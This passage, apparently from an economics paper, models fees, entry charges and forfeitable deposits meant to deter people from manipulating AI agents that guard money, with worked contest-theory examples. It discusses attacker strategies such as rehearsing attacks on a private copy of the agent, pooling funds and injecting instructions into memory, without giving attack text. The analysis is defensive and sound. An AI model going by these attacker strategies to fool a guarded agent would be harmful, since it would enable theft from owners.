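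Nobody attacks when the guard's strength R is at least the asset's value V. If nobody else is spending, an attacker's first dollar of effort raises their chance of success by about 1/R, so it is worth about V/R, which is at most a dollar when R is at least V. Spending by rivals only makes that dollar worth less. A guard of strength $100 therefore protects an asset worth $100, however many people want to take it. This is the break-even rule with R in place of c/p, so competition between attackers doesn't change the point at which the first attack becomes worthwhile.

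The breach probabilities are less reliable than this threshold because they depend on how quickly the returns to effort diminish. Suppose instead that money buys independent attempts, each with the same chance of success. The chance that all of them fail is then about e^(−X/R). *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) uses this form for a Tullock contest in which participants must also reach a set level of performance. If V is still $100, R is still $25, and each attacker's chance is still proportional to their share of the effort, a lone attacker spends about $35 and has a 75% chance of success. Two attackers spend about $57 in total and have a combined 90% chance of success. Attacks still stop when R reaches V.

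These calculations also assume that attackers decide in advance how much to spend. Attackers who pay per message and can see whether the money is still there, as they can with a wallet on a public blockchain, only have to decide whether to send the next message. If p is constant and above the break-even probability, they will keep sending messages until one attacker succeeds, as a lone attacker would, and the owner is certain to lose the $100.

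### Charging for effort and charging for entry

A charge can rise with the effort an attacker makes, or it can be a single payment for the right to take part.

If the operator charges t dollars for every dollar of effort, each dollar of effort costs an attacker 1 + t dollars in total. If writing and sending a message costs $2 in time and computation and the fee is $4, then t is 2. The charge has the same effect on attackers as dividing the value of the asset by 1 + t. Attacks stop when V/(1 + t) falls to R, which happens when t reaches V/R − 1. In the example V/R is 4, so the charge has to be $3 per dollar of effort. The table shows the breach probability at lower charges.

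| Charge per $1 of effort | One attacker | Two attackers | Very many attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| $1 | 29% | 38% | 50% |
| $2 | 13% | 18% | 25% |
| $3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The breach probability depends only on the number of attackers and on R(1 + t)/V. Doubling the cost of effort therefore protects the asset exactly as much as doubling the guard's strength.

A charge on effort works only because it weakens the attackers relative to a guard that doesn't pay it. Corchón's *The theory of contests* shows that in the ordinary Tullock contest, which has no guard, equilibrium effort is inversely proportional to the cost of effort. If that cost doubles, each attacker halves their effort and pays as much in total as before. Their relative chances don't change, and one of them still wins.

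A fee per message doesn't apply to private practice on a copy of the agent's model, so attackers have a reason to prepare more and send fewer messages. If the whole attack fits into one rehearsed message, the attacker pays only once, and the charge becomes a fixed entry fee.

A fixed entry fee, such as a charge for opening an account, doesn't change the value of an extra dollar of effort, so an attacker who has paid it tries as hard as they would have without it. The fee can only change how many attackers take part. In the example, two attackers gain $10.05 each before paying any fee, and one attacker alone gains $25. A fee below $10.05 deters neither of them. If the fee is between $10.05 and $25, only one can enter without expecting a loss. The breach probability then drops only from 63% to 50%, because the remaining attacker raises their effort from $21.65 to $25. A fee above $25 is needed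 to deter both.

A lone attacker's gain before the fee is (√V − √R)², which is a large share of V when the guard is weak. If an agent guards $50,000 and R is $1,000, the entry fee would have to be nearly $37,000 to deter the last attacker, and few honest users would pay that much.

The contest model can also show how much a fee-funded prize encourages spending. Corchón's survey includes contests in which the prize grows with the participants' total effort. If all the effort consists of fees and a fraction a of them goes into the prize, total spending in the Tullock contest becomes

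V(n − 1) / (n(1 − a))

where V is now the starting value of the prize. At Freysa's rate of 70%, players spend 3.3 times as much as they would for a fixed prize.

Suppose a guard of strength $25 protects this fee-funded prize, which starts at $100. A lone attacker spends about $58, compared with $25 if the prize were fixed at $100. The breach probability rises from 50% to 70%, and the prize grows to about $141. With two attackers, the breach probability rises from 63% to 84%. The guard strength needed to deter all attacks is the same as for a fixed prize, because the pot hasn't grown when the first player pays. But a slightly weaker guard may face much more effort than its designers planned for.

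### Free entry

So far the number of attackers has been fixed, but anyone who expects a profit from attacking a public agent can join in. In *Efficient rents 2 free entry and efficient rent seeking*, Higgins, Shughart and Tollison (1985) objected that earlier work left the number of competitors unexplained. In their model, each potential competitor faces an entry fee and decides at random whether to take part. In equilibrium, the probability of entering is such that entrants make no profit on average, and the number of entrants varies by chance.

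When this idea is applied to the two attackers in the example, the breach probability falls gradually as the entry fee rises. Suppose the fee is $15, neither attacker knows whether the other will pay it, and both learn who has entered before they choose their effort. Each then enters with probability 67%. Both enter 45% of the time, one enters 44% of the time and neither enters 11% of the time, which gives a breach probability of about 51%. The breach probability is 62% at a fee of $11 and 29% at $20. The sudden drop from 63% to 50% at $10.05 happens only if the second attacker knows that the first has already entered.

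Cornes and Hartley's 2002 paper describes that second situation, in which potential competitors decide in turn whether to enter and can see who has already entered. They count entry fees as part of competitors' spending. In an ordinary Tullock contest for $100 with an entry fee just under $25, only two people enter and each spends $25 on effort. An observer who sees only the effort would put dissipation at 50%, but with the fees it is almost 100%. With four competitors and r = 1/2, the visible effort is 37.5% of the prize, while effort and fees together total between 85.5% and 100%.

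Under full dissipation, the attackers as a group gain nothing, but the asset may still be unsafe. When the guard may keep the asset, attackers break even once their total outlay equals V multiplied by the breach probability, and that can happen when a breach is very likely. With an entry fee of $1, seven attackers enter the example contest. They spend about $65 on effort and $7 on fees and win about $72 on average, so they gain almost nothing while the owner loses the asset 72% of the time. With a $15 fee, only one attacker enters and gains $10 on average, but the breach probability is only 50%. The owner is therefore better off with the higher fee, even though attacking is more profitable.

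The attackers' total spending is no better as a measure of safety, because it can be the same against a weak guard and a strong one. Suppose a lone attacker wants an asset worth $100. The attacker spends $16 against a guard of strength $4 and succeeds 80% of the time, but spends the same amount against a guard of strength $64 and succeeds only 20% of the time. A small effort is enough against the weaker guard, and a larger effort isn't worth making against the stronger one.

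Fees that the operator keeps can offset part of the expected loss, but not all of it if attackers avoid bets that lose money on average. Such attackers will spend no more on fees and effort than they expect to win, which equals the operator's expected loss. In the example with very many attackers and a charge of $1 per dollar of effort, the operator collects $25 on average and loses $50. Fees could cover the losses only if honest users paid a large part of the fees, or if attackers spent more than their chances justify, as people in contest experiments often do.

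## Theory: when a charge removes weak attackers and leaves strong ones

Under the break-even rule, a charge drives out the least skilled attackers first, so the number of attempts falls and the average skill of the remaining attackers rises. Whether the asset is safer depends on how those attackers and the defender respond.

### Why sorting alone cannot raise the breach probability

Suppose attackers succeed or fail independently, and each behaves the same whether or not the others attack. The asset survives only if all of them fail, so

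breach probability = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)...(1 − pn)

Each term in brackets is at most 1. When a fee drives out one attacker, that attacker's term drops out, and the product of the remaining terms is at least as large as the original product. The breach probability therefore falls or stays the same, however skilled the remaining attackers are.

The success rate per attempt can still rise. In the earlier example of 1,000 casual attackers and five skilled ones, the $10 fee raised the average attempt's chance of success from about 0.035% to 5%, even though the probability of a breach fell. An operator who watched only the share of messages that succeeded would wrongly conclude that the fee had made the agent less safe.

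A charge can raise the breach probability only if it attracts an attacker who would otherwise have stayed away or improves the chances of one who would have attacked anyway.

### An expert kept out by amateurs

Suppose an agent guards $100,000. Three hundred amateurs each have one idea with a 0.1% chance of working, and each tries it once. An expert can spend $45,000 developing a method that has a 60% chance of working. The expert has to pay before the amateurs attack, but attacks after them. One attempt shows whether the method works, so the expert doesn't retry.

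When the fee is $5, all the amateurs take part, because each attempt earns $100 on average before the fee. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^300, or 26%, so the expert has a 74% chance of finding the money still there. The preparation is then worth 0.74 × 0.6 × $100,000, or about $44,400. That is less than it costs, so the expert stays out, and the breach probability is 26%.

With a $150 fee, the amateurs leave. The expert now expects to win $60,000 at a cost of $45,150, so the expert attacks. There is one attempt instead of as many as 300, but the breach probability rises to 60% and the owner's expected loss rises from about $26,000 to $60,000. Raising the fee further makes no difference until it reaches about $15,000, which eliminates the expert's expected profit.

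Capping what the agent can release is far cheaper. With a cap of $74,000, the expert expects to win $44,400 and stays out even if there are no amateurs. An $80 fee is then enough to deter the amateurs too.

More generally, let s be the chance that the asset survives the amateurs, P the expert's chance of success and K the cost of preparation. If the low fee is negligible, raising it to a level c that deters the amateurs increases the breach probability when

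sPV < K < PV − c and P > 1 − s

Under the first condition, the expert stays out while the amateurs are present and enters once they leave. Under the second, the expert is more dangerous than all the amateurs together. Few combinations of numbers satisfy both conditions. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Version of the example | Breach probability at $5 | Breach probability at $150 |
|---|---|---|
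| As described | 26% | 60% |
| The expert strikes before the amateurs | 70% | 60% |
| The expert starts preparing only after the amateurs have failed | 70% | 60% |
| Preparation costs $40,000 | 70% | 60% |
| Preparation costs $65,000 | 26% | 0% |
| There are 200 amateurs | 67% | 60% |
| There are 1,000 amateurs | 63% | 60% |

The higher fee does harm only in the first row, and that result is especially sensitive to timing. At least 288 of the 300 amateurs must attack before the expert, or the expert enters at the low fee as well as the high one. The expert must also be unable to wait and see whether the money survives. That could be true if the agent holds the money only briefly, but if it guards a fixed sum for years, the expert has plenty of time to wait.

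The expert also has to be close to indifferent about attacking. In the example, preparation costs 75% of what the expert would expect to win without amateurs, so the amateurs must have at least a 25% chance of taking the asset to keep the expert away. If preparation cost only half of the expected winnings, they would need a 50% chance. Amateurs can therefore keep out an expert who expects a large profit only if they have a high chance of taking the asset themselves.

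A second expert doesn't necessarily change the result. If two identical experts both prepared and attacked in random order, each would have a 42% chance of getting the money. That chance is worth $42,000, which is less than the preparation costs, so an expert who knows that another has already prepared will stay out. If neither knows about the other, both may attack, and the breach probability at the higher fee is 84%.

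### Fees that enlarge the prize

A fee-funded prize can attract an expert without driving out any amateurs. If the asset in the example is worth $70,000 instead, the expert expects to win at most $42,000. That is too little to justify $45,000 of preparation, so the breach probability is 26% when messages are free.

Now the operator charges $50 and adds 70% of it to the prize, as Freysa did. The amateurs still attack, because an attempt is worth at least $70 to them. If all 300 fail, the prize has grown to $80,500. An expert who has been watching can now prepare an attack and expect to gain about $3,250 after all costs, provided nobody else attacks in the meantime. The overall breach probability is 70%, whereas it would have stayed at 26% if the operator had kept the $50 fees. An $80 fee would have deterred the first amateur, so the prize would not have grown.

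This route doesn't depend on differences in skill. Ghosh and McAfee (2012), in *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry*, studied contests in which equally able people decide whether to enter and how good an entry to produce, and even a poor entry costs something. They proved that a small entry fee, paid to the winner, can improve the best entry even though fewer people take part. The result requires each further unit of quality to raise the cost by a smaller percentage than the one before.

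Two attackers are enough to show the effect. Suppose the attacker with the better attack wins $100, and an attack of quality q costs $20 + q. Without a fee, each attacker enters with probability 80%, and the best attack has an average quality of 46.9, counting no attack as zero. With a $5 fee that goes to the winner, each enters with probability 76%, but the average rises to 47.6. If the operator burns the $5 instead, the average falls to 42.2.

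### Attempts the defender would have learned from

Driving out amateurs also deprives the operator of the warnings that their failures give, and this loss can outweigh the benefit of the fee.

In the example of the $100,000 asset, suppose the expert's preparation costs only $10,000, so the expert attacks at either fee. If the operator learns nothing from the amateurs, the higher fee lowers the breach probability from 70% to 60% by deterring them. Now suppose each amateur has a 0.2% chance of revealing the weakness the expert relies on, and the operator fixes it before the expert attacks. Across 300 attempts, the chance that at least one reveals it is about 45%, which lowers the expert's chance of success from 60% to 33%. The breach probability with the amateurs is then 50%, so deterring them raises it by 10 percentage points.

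The two effects balance when each amateur has about a 0.09% chance of revealing the weakness, slightly less than their chance of taking the money. So for this agent, the amateurs are worth having if they reveal the expert's method about as often as they take the money. Operators benefit from this only if they read the messages, recognise a near miss and act on it quickly, so those who ignore failed attempts lose nothing by pricing the amateurs out.

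Paid testers could replace the lost information without putting the asset at risk. The operator could also offer a free practice version of the agent that holds no money, and record what people try. But attackers could practise on it too, and would have no reason to reveal their best method before using it on the real agent.

### Practice on a private copy

An attacker who practises on a private copy of the agent, as described earlier, may pay the fee only once, at the end.

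Suppose a message has a 0.1% chance of fooling an agent that guards $100,000. A fee above $100 per message deters an attacker who has to search on the real agent. On a private copy, each try might cost 10 cents in computation, so finding a method that works costs about $100 on average. If half of the methods that work on the copy also work on the real agent, the attacker then has a 50% chance of success with the first paid message, and only a fee of nearly $50,000 would make the attack unprofitable. A search cost of $100 is plausible, since Timm and colleagues found an average of $58 for one model's misuse safeguards, though their attackers wanted harmful text rather than money.

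When a copy is this cheap, attackers will use one whatever the fee, so the fee has little effect on them. But a fee can persuade attackers to build an expensive copy they would otherwise do without. Suppose an attacker has time for only one of two plans. The first is to message the real agent until the operator blocks them after 200 attempts, which has an 18% chance of success and is worth about $18,100 if messages are free. The second is to spend $35,000 on a faithful copy and a thorough search, then send the real agent one message with a 50% chance of success, for an expected gain of $15,000. If messages are free, the attacker chooses the first plan. A $150 fee makes every attempt in that plan lose money on average, while the second plan still has an expected gain of $14,850. The attacker therefore switches to the second plan, which raises the breach probability from 18% to 50%, and the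 operator receives one message instead of up to 200.

In this example the fee gives the same person a reason to become a stronger attacker, rather than selecting a different attacker who is already stronger. The effect is the same if each message requires computation instead of money, because an attacker who needs only one message does the computation only once.

The best protection is to make copies of the agent less faithful. If only 5% of methods that work on the copy also work on the real agent, a fee of about $5,000 deters the attacker in the first example. Keeping the agent's instructions secret and changing the agent often both help. Publishing the agent's code, as Freysa's developers did, makes copies more faithful.

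### What carries over from contest design

Economists have studied entry fees and exclusion mainly for organisers who want more effort, such as a company running a research competition. Moldovanu and Sela (2000) point out in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* that competitors' equilibrium behaviour doesn't depend on what the organiser wants. A defender can therefore use the predictions about who enters and how hard they try, but has to reconsider the advice, which is meant to increase effort.

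The sorting result also holds in their model, where competitors know their own ability but not their rivals'. In one example, a unit of effort costs each of three potential competitors between $0.50 and $1, with every cost in that range equally likely. If the prize is $100, a $1 entry fee excludes the least able 10% of people and a $25 fee excludes the least able half. The weakest person who enters at $25 wins only if both rivals stay out, which has a one in four chance, so their expected winnings equal the fee.

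The fee also makes the remaining competitors try less. The weakest entrant makes no effort because there is nobody weaker to beat, and everyone stronger can reduce their effort by the same amount. If the cost of effort is proportional to effort, the most able possible competitor spends $62 on effort with the $25 fee and $77 when entry is free.

This is encouraging for a defender, but it assumes that rivals are an attacker's only obstacle. An attacker also has to beat the agent's defences, which don't weaken when other attackers leave. In the earlier model of a guarded asset, a lone attacker spent $25, while two attackers spent $21.65 each.

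Moldovanu and Sela also show that an organiser who wants as little total effort as possible should split the prize equally between two winners. In the example, this reduces effort by about 15%. Dividing an asset between two agents would have this effect only if nobody could take both halves. If the agents share a weakness, an attacker could use the same method to take both.

Exclusion can also work in the other direction. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *Rigging the lobbying process*, found that a politician who wants lobbyists to spend as much as possible may do best by excluding those who value the political favour most. This result is known as the exclusion principle. Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, explain that a bidder far ahead of the others discourages them, so removing that bidder can intensify the competition. Suppose three bidders value a prize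 at $100, $60 and $58. If all three can bid, only the top two do, and they spend an average of $48 in total. If the first is excluded, the other two spend an average of $57 in total.

It would be a mistake for the owner of an asset to reverse the advice and welcome the strongest attacker for discouraging the others. In an all-pay auction somebody always wins, so the politician can be indifferent about who it is. The owner wants nobody to win, and the strongest attacker is the most likely to. But in both settings, removing a competitor can bring in others who had stayed away. In the amateur and expert example, the crowd discourages others from entering, as the favourite does in the auction.

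Gale and Stegeman show that the exclusion principle depends on the prize going to the highest bidder. If the politician requires the strongest bidder to beat the others by a set margin, excluding that bidder never increases average spending. With two bidders who value the prize at $100 and $60, the best margin raises average spending from $48 to about $88. An operator can't easily copy this rule, because it requires knowing in advance which sender is strongest.

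A fee or exclusion that removes a weak competitor can also raise each remaining competitor's effort while lowering the total. *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* (Fullerton and McAfee, 1996) analyses research contests that follow Tullock's formula. Firms with high costs may drop out even if entry is free, because stronger rivals leave them too little chance of winning. Suppose two firms pay $1 per unit of effort, a third pays $1.50, and the prize is $100. By the paper's formulas, all three compete. If the third firm leaves, each strong firm raises its effort from 24.5 units to 25, but the total falls from 57 to 50. For a defender, the strong competitors' added effort is small compared with the effort removed.

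In Fullerton and McAfee's model, a sponsor wants to buy research cheaply. Under certain conditions on the firms' costs, the sponsor should admit only two firms, and it can identify the most efficient ones by auctioning the right to enter. The same auction would be a poor way to ration access to an agent that guards money, because the expert in the earlier example could bid almost $15,000 for one message, far more than a customer with an ordinary question would.

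More recent papers disagree about how shortlists affect effort. *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) studies an organiser who admits only the ablest entrants, and concludes that every admitted player would try hardest if there were no shortlist. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the strongest player tries hardest when the organiser admits only two people and gives the winner the whole prize.

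Liu and colleagues' paper and Sun and colleagues' paper differ over what an admitted player should believe about the others. If three entrants compete for two places, a player of exactly median ability has a 1/4 chance that both others are weaker, a 1/2 chance that one is weaker and one stronger, and a 1/4 chance that both are stronger, in which case the player isn't admitted. Once admitted, the player therefore has a 1/3 chance of being the stronger of the two. Liu and colleagues' formula gives this answer, but Sun and colleagues' gives 1/5. Sun and colleagues' admitted players are therefore too pessimistic about their chances, which casts doubt on the conclusion that shortlists always reduce effort.

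A later model, in *When Everyone Can Submit* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), avoids this difficulty by telling the admitted players the ability of the best person excluded. When effort costs are proportional to effort and there are many entrants, admitting only the top two raises the best performance by a third compared with open entry, while total performance is the same for any shortlist size. A public fee resembles this cut-off, because attackers can work out the break-even probability and infer that anyone who pays is probably above it. But a fee doesn't fix the number of entrants, and it takes money from those who remain, which lowers their effort in Moldovanu and Sela's model. The shortlist models also need an organiser who can rank entrants by ability, and an operator who could do that would turn away the strongest attackers rather than the weakest.

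### Skill and wealth

The break-even rule assumes that everyone can afford the fee. If some people can't, a charge also selects for wealth, and it may remove a stronger attacker while keeping a weaker one who can pay.

Suppose the asset is worth $100,000 and each attempt costs $1,000, so the break-even probability is 1%. Someone with a 5% chance per attempt but only $800 can't try even once, although an attempt would be worth $5,000 to them on average. Someone with a 2% chance per attempt and $20,000 can make 20 attempts and has a 33% chance of success. Caution has a similar effect. Someone with $5,000 in savings may refuse to risk $1,000 on a 5% chance, even though the bet is favourable on average, while a wealthy person accepts it.

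A fee can keep out more attackers than the break-even rule predicts, because some lack the cash to pay it. The expert's $45,000 of preparation may be mostly unpaid time. If that expert has only $2,000 in cash, a $3,000 fee keeps them out, although a richer expert would pay a fee of almost $15,000.

A backer can remove this obstacle by paying the $3,000 in return for a tenth of the prize. The backer can expect $6,000 back, and the expert still expects $54,000 for $45,000 worth of work. But the backer has to trust the expert's claim that the method has a 60% chance of working, and people with worthless methods will ask for money too. The expert could prove the claim by revealing the method, but the backer could then use it without the expert.

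Pooling spreads the cost and the risk. Twenty people can each put $50 towards a $1,000 attempt and share the prize equally. They have to trust whoever sends the message not to direct the prize to a private wallet, although they could name a shared wallet that needs several members' approval to spend.

When attackers can borrow or pool money, a fee selects less for wealth but still selects for skill. An attempt with a 0.1% chance of winning $100,000 returns $100 on average, so a $150 fee makes it a losing bet whether one person or a group of 300 pays it. A group can overcome this only by also combining ideas, so that its attempts are more likely to work.

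An operator therefore can't rely on attackers being poor, especially when the prize is large enough to attract backers. The fee excludes honest users more reliably, because they have no prize to share with a lender. A fee too high for an expert with $2,000 is also too high for almost any customer with an ordinary question.

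## Theory: deposits that are lost when an attack is detected

A deposit is meant to deter attackers without charging honest users a high fee. How well it works depends mostly on how often the judge is right.

### How large the deposit has to be

To send one message, the sender first deposits D dollars in an account that neither they nor the agent can draw on. After the agent responds, a judge decides whether the message was an attack. The sender forfeits the deposit if it was and gets it back otherwise.

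Let q be the chance that the judge recognises a failed attack. Suppose for now that an attacker who succeeds takes V and gets the deposit back before anyone notices. Each attempt then gains V with probability p and costs D with probability (1 − p)q, so it loses money on average if

D > pV / ((1 − p)q)

If the agent guards $50,000, each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the judge recognises 80% of failed attacks, a deposit of about $314 is enough. By the break-even rule, a flat fee would have to be $250.

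An honest user loses the deposit only when the judge makes a mistake. If f is the chance of a false alarm, r the interest rate the user could have earned and T the time the money is locked, each message costs an honest user

fD + rTD

If one honest message in 1,000 triggers a false alarm, the first term is about $0.31. Locking $314 for a day at 5% a year adds about 4 cents. The flat fee with the same effect on the attacker would cost this user $250 per message.

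Ignoring the cost of locking up money, the fee costs honest users (1 − p)q/f times as much as the deposit, or about 800 times as much here. The deposit's advantage shrinks quickly as false alarms become more common. If the judge wrongly flags one honest message in 20, each message costs an honest user almost $16 on average.

These figures assume a separate deposit for each message awaiting a verdict. If one deposit covers a whole account, the attacker can send 100 messages before the first verdict arrives, which gives them a 39% chance of taking the $50,000 while risking only $314. The operator can prevent this by demanding a new deposit for each message, but an honest user who sends 20 messages before the first verdict must then lock up about $6,300. Making users wait for each verdict ties up less money but slows the conversation.

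### Skilled attacks are harder to recognise

If a skilled attacker has a 10% chance of success per attempt and the judge recognises only 20% of the failed attacks, the deposit has to be about $27,800. A higher success rate and a lower detection rate are likely to go together, because a message that nearly fools the agent probably looks much like an ordinary request. The table adds two more attackers, with the same $50,000 asset and one false alarm per 1,000 honest messages.

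| Chance of success per attempt | Failed attacks recognised | Flat fee needed | Deposit needed | Honest user's loss to false alarms, per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 80% | $250 | $314 | $0.31 |
| 2% | 50% | $1,000 | $2,041 | $2.04 |
| 10% | 20% | $5,000 | $27,778 | $27.78 |
| 50% | 5% | $25,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Deterring an attacker with a 10% chance of success takes a fee 20 times as large as deterring the weakest attacker does, but a deposit 88 times as large. A deposit therefore favors skilled attackers even more than a fee does. If the operator sets the deposit at $314, the attacker with a 10% chance still gains about $4,900 per attempt on average.

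An attacker can also reuse a deposit until the judge takes it, and the chance of succeeding before then is p/(p + (1 − p)q). This is 0.6% for the weakest attacker in the table but 36% for the one with a 10% chance per attempt, so a skilled attacker who can afford only one deposit is still dangerous.

The million-dollar deposit in the last row is so large because this attacker rarely fails, and the rule punishes only failures. The operator can correct this by keeping every deposit locked until the owner would have noticed a theft. If every thief then forfeits the deposit, the condition becomes

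D > pV / (p + (1 − p)q)

The deposit in the last row falls from $1,000,000 to about $47,600, and the one in the row above falls from $27,778 to about $17,900. The deposit never has to exceed V, because a thief who forfeits V loses at least as much as they take. But few customers would lock up $47,600 to ask an ordinary question. The owner also has to trace the theft to the right sender, which is difficult if the attack used instructions that someone planted in the agent's memory weeks earlier.

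Real judges may produce many more false alarms than the example assumes. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) tested software that checks an agent's recorded actions against fixed rules. Across three benchmarks, it caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. When the agents also recorded permissions and security-relevant actions in a structured form, detection rose to 79.8% and false positives to 7.4%. These rates are for detecting rule violations by agents rather than attacks by users, so they may not apply here. If they did, deterring the weakest attacker in the table would still require a deposit of about $315, but false alarms would cost an honest user about $23 per message instead of $0.31.

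### Punishment, detection and wealth

The deposit condition follows the reasoning of the economist Gary Becker in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. Raising either the chance of conviction or the punishment then reduces the number of offences. For someone who cares only about the average result, a tenfold drop in the chance of conviction cancels a tenfold rise in the punishment. A $314 deposit with 80% detection therefore deters such an attacker as much as a $3,140 deposit with 8% detection.

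For the same expected loss, a small chance of a large loss is a better deterrent for people who dislike risk, while frequent smaller losses work better on people who enjoy it. Becker cites estimates for seven kinds of serious crime in the United States, in which the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect than the punishment. He took this as a sign that offenders like risk. If people who attack agents are similar, raising the judge's chance of detecting an attack by a given percentage deters them more than raising the deposit by the same percentage.

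The effect on honest users is another reason to improve the judge before raising the deposit. Becker treated a fine as a transfer from the offender to everyone else, with almost no net cost to society, whereas police and courts are expensive. This reasoning favours catching few people and fining them heavily. But honest users also have to pay a deposit in advance, so making it ten times as large ties up ten times as much of their money and makes them lose ten times as much in each false alarm.

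The punishment also can't exceed what the offender has to lose. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people who can't pay the full damages they owe and so have too little reason to avoid causing harm. A deposit guarantees that the sender has something to lose, but it is usually all an anonymous sender can lose. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that requiring people to own a minimum amount before taking part in a risky activity can improve their behaviour but may keep out people with few assets. A $314 deposit likewise excludes a customer who doesn't have $314 to spare, even though using the agent would cost them only about 35 cents on average.

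A company could charge such customers a small fee to put up their deposits. But if it covered the lost deposits itself and couldn't tell which customers were attackers, its customers could attack the agent without risking their own money.

### Bonds attached to email

In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) proposed a deposit for email from strangers. The recipient announces the size of the deposit, and the system delivers a stranger's message only if the sender pays the deposit. After reading the message, the recipient decides whether to keep the deposit or return it. The sender's expected cost is the size of the deposit multiplied by the chance that the recipient keeps it.

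Suppose the bond is 5 cents, and recipients keep it for 90% of advertisements but only 1% of messages from old friends. On average, an advertisement costs its sender 4.5 cents and a friend's message costs 0.05 cents. A flat tax on email would charge both senders the same. The senders know what they are sending, so the bond gives advertisers a reason to write only to people likely to be interested.

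Loder and colleagues found that, under some conditions, the bond leaves recipients better off than a free filter that never makes mistakes. The filter blocks every message that isn't worth the recipient's time, while the bond lets a sender pay the recipient to read such a message. This works because an unwanted email takes only a minute or so of the recipient's time, which a few cents can make up for. But a successful attack on an agent can cost the owner thousands of dollars, which no ordinary bond would cover.

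Emails are also easier to judge, because recipients know whether they wanted a message once they have read it, while an agent's owner has to work out whether a plausible request was sincere. Loder and colleagues would let recipients exempt senders they have come to trust, so that the bond applies only to first contact. This would be risky for an agent that guards money, because an attacker could send a harmless first message and then attack without a deposit.

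### Stakes on blockchains

Researchers have studied deposits most closely on blockchains, which are shared records of transactions that many independent computers maintain. In Bitcoin, these computers compete for rewards by doing costly calculations. Anyone who controls most of the computing power can rewrite recent transactions and spend the same money twice.

Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, calculated the cost of making this attack unprofitable without help from the law. Because anyone can join, participants together spend about as much on computation as they receive in rewards. An attacker has to outspend them only for the length of the attack, so the rewards must always be large relative to what an attack would yield. In Budish's base case, participants must receive at least 5% of the attack's value every ten minutes, so protection against a $1 billion attack costs about $2.6 trillion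 a year. This cost doubles if the attack's value doubles.

A flat fee on messages has to rise in proportion to the value of the asset, and everyone pays it whether or not anyone attacks. Budish found that security becomes far cheaper if attackers lose their equipment or savings as well as the cost of using them during the attack. With his figures for Bitcoin, the cost of security falls by a factor of about 2,500. For the same reason, a deposit that is lost when an attack is detected costs honest users less than a fee.

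The deposit still has to grow in proportion to the asset because it is the only punishment. Courts can impose penalties much larger than any deposit, and Budish points out that a credible threat of prosecution can deter many people at little extra cost. An operator that knows its users' identities can add that threat to the deposit.

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, requires the people who run it, called validators, to lock up currency as a deposit. Validators sign each new block of transactions. If a validator signs two conflicting blocks, the two signatures are proof, and the network can confiscate, or "slash", the deposit.

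In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) asked when a network can confiscate attackers' deposits before the attackers cash out. Honest participants need to receive proof of who is guilty before then, and they have to agree on the confiscation.

If messages can take any amount of time to arrive, slashing can't be guaranteed against attackers who control at least a third of the stake. They can show conflicting records to two groups of honest participants and sell their stake before the groups compare records. Slashing can work if messages arrive within a known time, honest validators stay online and the attackers control less than two-thirds of the stake. Stakes must then stay locked for longer than the longest possible delay.

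Larger groups of attackers can block their own punishment, because slashing is a transaction that validators have to approve. Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026), in *Too Late to Slash*, showed that such a group can form without risk. Validators sign up through a public contract, which starts the attack only if enough have joined to keep the slashing transactions out of the record. If too few join, nobody has signed conflicting blocks, so nobody can lose their stake. Joining is worthwhile for any positive gain, however large the stake. The attack is idealised and needs a very large group, but the underlying problem is general. Ordinary collateral works because a lender or a court can seize it without the borrower's cooperation, whereas these attackers can block the seizure of their stakes.

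### When one transaction can empty the agent

An attack on an agent can be over in seconds. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) notes that injected instructions often try to trigger a transfer or an approval within a single interaction. By the time a judge has read the message, the money may be impossible to recover. The operator can still take the attacker's deposit if it stays locked for longer than it takes to notice the theft and reach a verdict. Locking deposits is easier for an operator than for a blockchain, because one account can hold them and nobody has to coordinate thousands of validators.

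The agent must have no control over the account that holds the deposits. Otherwise an attacker who fools the agent can recover their own deposit and take everyone else's. If 100 users each have $314 in the same wallet as the $50,000, a successful attack yields $81,400.

Guilt is much harder to prove here than on a blockchain. Any computer can check that a validator signed two conflicting blocks, but a thief and a genuine customer might send an agent the same request for a refund. A judge then has to infer the sender's intention, so q and f matter much more.

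Deterrence also depends on how much an attacker can take before someone notices. *TEE^BFT* (Shamis, Stephenson and Zhou, 2025) models cloud companies that might collude to steal secrets from secure hardware in their data centres. It estimates that the hardware could safely protect about $1.19 trillion if there were three colluders, a 15% chance of detection and a $135 billion penalty for each company. This assumes that the colluders could extract only 6% of the value before anyone stopped them. If they could take all of it at once, the same formula would give about $71 billion.

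An operator can lower this share by delaying transfers. Suppose the agent waits an hour before sending each transfer, and in that time the judge stops half of the successful attacks and takes those attackers' deposits. The deposit needed to deter the attacker with a 10% chance per attempt then falls from about $27,800 to about $10,900.

### Who judges and who gets the forfeited money

If an operator both judges messages and keeps forfeited deposits, it profits from false accusations. For an agent that receives 1,000 honest messages a day with a $314 deposit on each, raising the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1% earns the operator about $2,800 more a day. Few individual users could detect the change.

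Loder and colleagues faced the same problem with email recipients, who can keep the bond from a message they were glad to receive. They gave some reasons why recipients might not do this, including concern for their reputation and competition for senders' attention. They also suggested giving forfeited bonds to other people or a charity, which removes the reason to make false claims.

*ZK API Usage Credits* (Crapis and Buterin, February 2026) applies this idea to people who use language models. The system lets users pay for requests anonymously, and it requires two deposits. The first covers payment. Each request uses a numbered ticket, which corresponds to a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the user's secret key. A request reveals one point on the line, which isn't enough to find the key. If a user spends the same ticket on two different requests, the two points reveal the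 key, and anyone who has them can claim the first deposit.

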